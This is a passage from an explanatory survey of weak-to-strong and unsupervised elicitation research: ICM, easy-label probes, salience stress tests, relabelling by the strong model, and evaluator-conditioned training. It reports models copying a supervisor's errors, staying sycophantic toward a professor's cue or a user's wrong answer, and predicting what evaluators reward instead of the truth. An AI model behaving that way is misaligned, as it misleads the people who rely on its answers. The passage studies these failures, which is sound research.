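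The misconceptions task, TruthfulQA, is the most relevant to human supervisors. The popular wrong answers to its questions could also form a coherent set, but ICM produced labels about as good as the true ones with Llama 3 70B, and somewhat worse ones with the 8B model. Truth thus appears to have been more salient than popular error in the larger model. However, reference works correct these misconceptions, just as they give the right answer to the question about Australia's capital.

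ICM's score does not favour truth over other coherent rules. To show this limit, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, although a rule about one word would have made the labels easy to predict from one another. ICM could miss the truth in the same way if the supervisor's opinion were a more natural reading of the task for the model.

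In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that simpler methods achieve much of ICM's success, but only with small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on true labels worked better, probably because larger training runs teach the model something new. They also warn that these methods may fail where people hold salient, consistent beliefs that are wrong.

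### Correct labels on easy questions

Developers could also train only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope the student generalizes to harder ones. This removes the reward for copying mistakes, but by the second argument in the ELK report, correct labels on easy questions still can't separate $f$ from $g$, so the outcome depends on salience.

Easy labels can rule out other distractions, but only if those distractions vary among the easy questions. Training a head on number comparisons gives it no signal about whether to ignore political leaning, because none of the comparisons are political.

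Burns and colleagues trained models on easy examples that were all correctly labeled. In chess, they fine-tuned models on puzzles whose difficulty rating for human players was below a cutoff of between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on average over all puzzles, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more they were no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

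### Stress tests with a more salient feature

Canavan and colleagues tested many of these methods on data in which something other than the truth is prominent. For most of the tests they used Llama 3.1 8B without any fine-tuning. Each maths question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was correct. They then added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random:

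| Added feature | How it appeared | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy cue | The prompt said that a professor had given that solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | Past or future instead of present | Within 2 points of the original |

The methods included:

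- asking the model directly, or after a few examples with random labels
- "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples (a cheaper relative of ICM)
- CCS and PCA probes
- a probe trained on easy number comparisons
- a probe trained on CCS and the easy labels together
- weighted combinations of many probes

The professor's opinion, the feature most like a supervisor's answer, did the most damage. Canavan and colleagues suggest this was simply because it was the most salient of the three.

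Two other tasks used features that occur naturally in the data. The first used LIAR, a set of political statements labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political leaning, which is unrelated. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked about political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when it asked about factual correctness. The second task used Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual-explicitness labels, or better.

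Combining probes helped on one of these tasks. The researchers weighted up to 256 PCA directions, either by whether each one agreed with the combination so far or by how well it did on the easy number comparisons. These combinations avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. The probe trained on CCS and easy labels together followed political leaning on LIAR, as did the probe trained on easy labels alone. Cluster-Norm, a method designed to cancel distracting features, didn't appreciably help CCS or PCA ignore the professor's opinion.

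Easy labels did better when the problem was an unbalanced training set. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on a set in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise report that training on easy questions works poorly when the hard questions differ enough from them.

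Some methods also gave confident answers to questions that have no true answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal opinions as correct.

CCS and PCA can't tell which end of their direction means "true", so the researchers chose whichever end scored better, which favored these methods. But the tests were also unusually hard, because the professor was right only half the time. Following a supervisor who is right 90% of the time would reduce accuracy much less, though the copying would also be harder to notice. The tests did not include fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so they don't show how well the confidence loss would have worked.

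### Letting the strong model rewrite the labels

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue against training directly on weak labels. They treat the strong model as a mixture of several "concepts", each a different linear rule for answering. One of these is the rule that developers want, and the supervisor follows a biased version of it.

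Let $B_w$ be the supervisor's squared bias and $B_s$ that of the original strong model. Let $\eta$ be the strength of a penalty that keeps the student close to the original model. They prove that the student's expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{B_w + \eta^2 B_s}{(1 + \eta)^2}$$

plus a further term that is never negative. Without the penalty, the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias, as in the construction. With a very strong penalty, it keeps the original model's bias instead.

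If $B_w = B_s = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, the bound is between 0.5 and 0.75, so it rules out a perfect student but allows one that is better than both. Wu and Sahai's more favourable theorem about training on weak labels concerns a supervisor whose errors are spread over many faint features, rather than one with a fixed bias.

The alternative that Somerstep and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt.
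2. Have the strong model answer the remaining training questions itself.
3. Fine-tune it on those new answers instead of the supervisor's.

The examples only need to indicate which concept the supervisor has in mind. With $m$ examples in the prompt and $n$ new answers, the student's squared error is at most about

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n} + \sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{k^*}}\, e^{-m\rho},$$

where $d$ is the number of input features, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the answers, $\pi_k$ the strong model's initial weight on concept $k$, and $k^*$ the right concept. The rate $\rho$ is higher for a better supervisor. Both terms shrink to zero with enough data, even though the supervisor is biased.

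This works because the supervisor's biased rule is not one of the strong model's concepts. The theorem assumes that the concepts are at right angles to each other and that the supervisor's rule overlaps only with the correct one. If the strong model also has a concept for "what this supervisor would say", that concept fits the examples better than the truth does, and adding examples makes the model more likely to use it. A short prompt might avoid this. If the supervisor is wrong a tenth of the time, eight examples contain no mistakes about 43% of the time, and which concept the model uses then depends on which was more likely to begin with.

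In the main experiment, weak models taught stronger ones to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given pirate-style examples, correctly named Paul Newman in the same style. GPT-4o then graded the fine-tuned students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and style. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student, the scores on TruthfulQA questions were:

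| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling by the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Bootstrapping means training an intermediate model on the weak labels, then training the final student on the intermediate model's answers. Somerstep and colleagues could not change the loss for OpenAI's models, so instead of using the confidence loss, they trained on both the supervisor's answer and the student's own answer to each question. The content of the student's answers stayed accurate, but the student learned little of the style.

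The pirate task suits relabelling well because the style the supervisor teaches is separate from the facts it gets wrong. Mathematics is a harder test. GPT-3.5 often became much worse at it after training on weak labels, but improved after training on its own relabelled answers. The gains for GPT-4o-mini were small. Somerstep and colleagues therefore propose comparing a student with both its supervisor and the same strong model before any weak supervision. A student can have a positive PGR and still be no better than that strong model.

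### Telling the model how good its supervisor is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes the evaluator in each prompt, in the hope that the model will extrapolate to a better evaluator than any in training. Unlike the other methods, this one can benefit from a model that encodes both $f$ and $g$, because the model can learn from the description when to use each.

In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether it was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing with the user. In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt showed as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. In the final test, the prompt gave a level of 0%.

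| | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to follow the level, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic, a difference the averages don't show.

This extrapolation is milder than it seems. When $s$ is below 1 (a level below 67%), the honest reply already earns more. Half of the training examples therefore rewarded honesty about wrong answers, and the description identified which half. Without the description, the two replies earned the same on average. The experiment shows that a model can learn to tell good feedback from bad when the prompt identifies which is which, but not that it can surpass the best feedback it received.

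In the other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned from political writing with four known slants, two progressive and two conservative, and the final prompt described an unbiased evaluator. A language model judged 64.8% of Llama's answer pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% without this training, but it refused to answer more often. The desired behaviour lies between the slants in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test the case where all the evaluators share an error.

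The method also depends on the model taking the description of an ideal evaluator at face value. The model might instead infer that no such evaluator exists and predict what real evaluators would reward. The researchers expect the model to rely on the description at least somewhat, but say they are uncertain.
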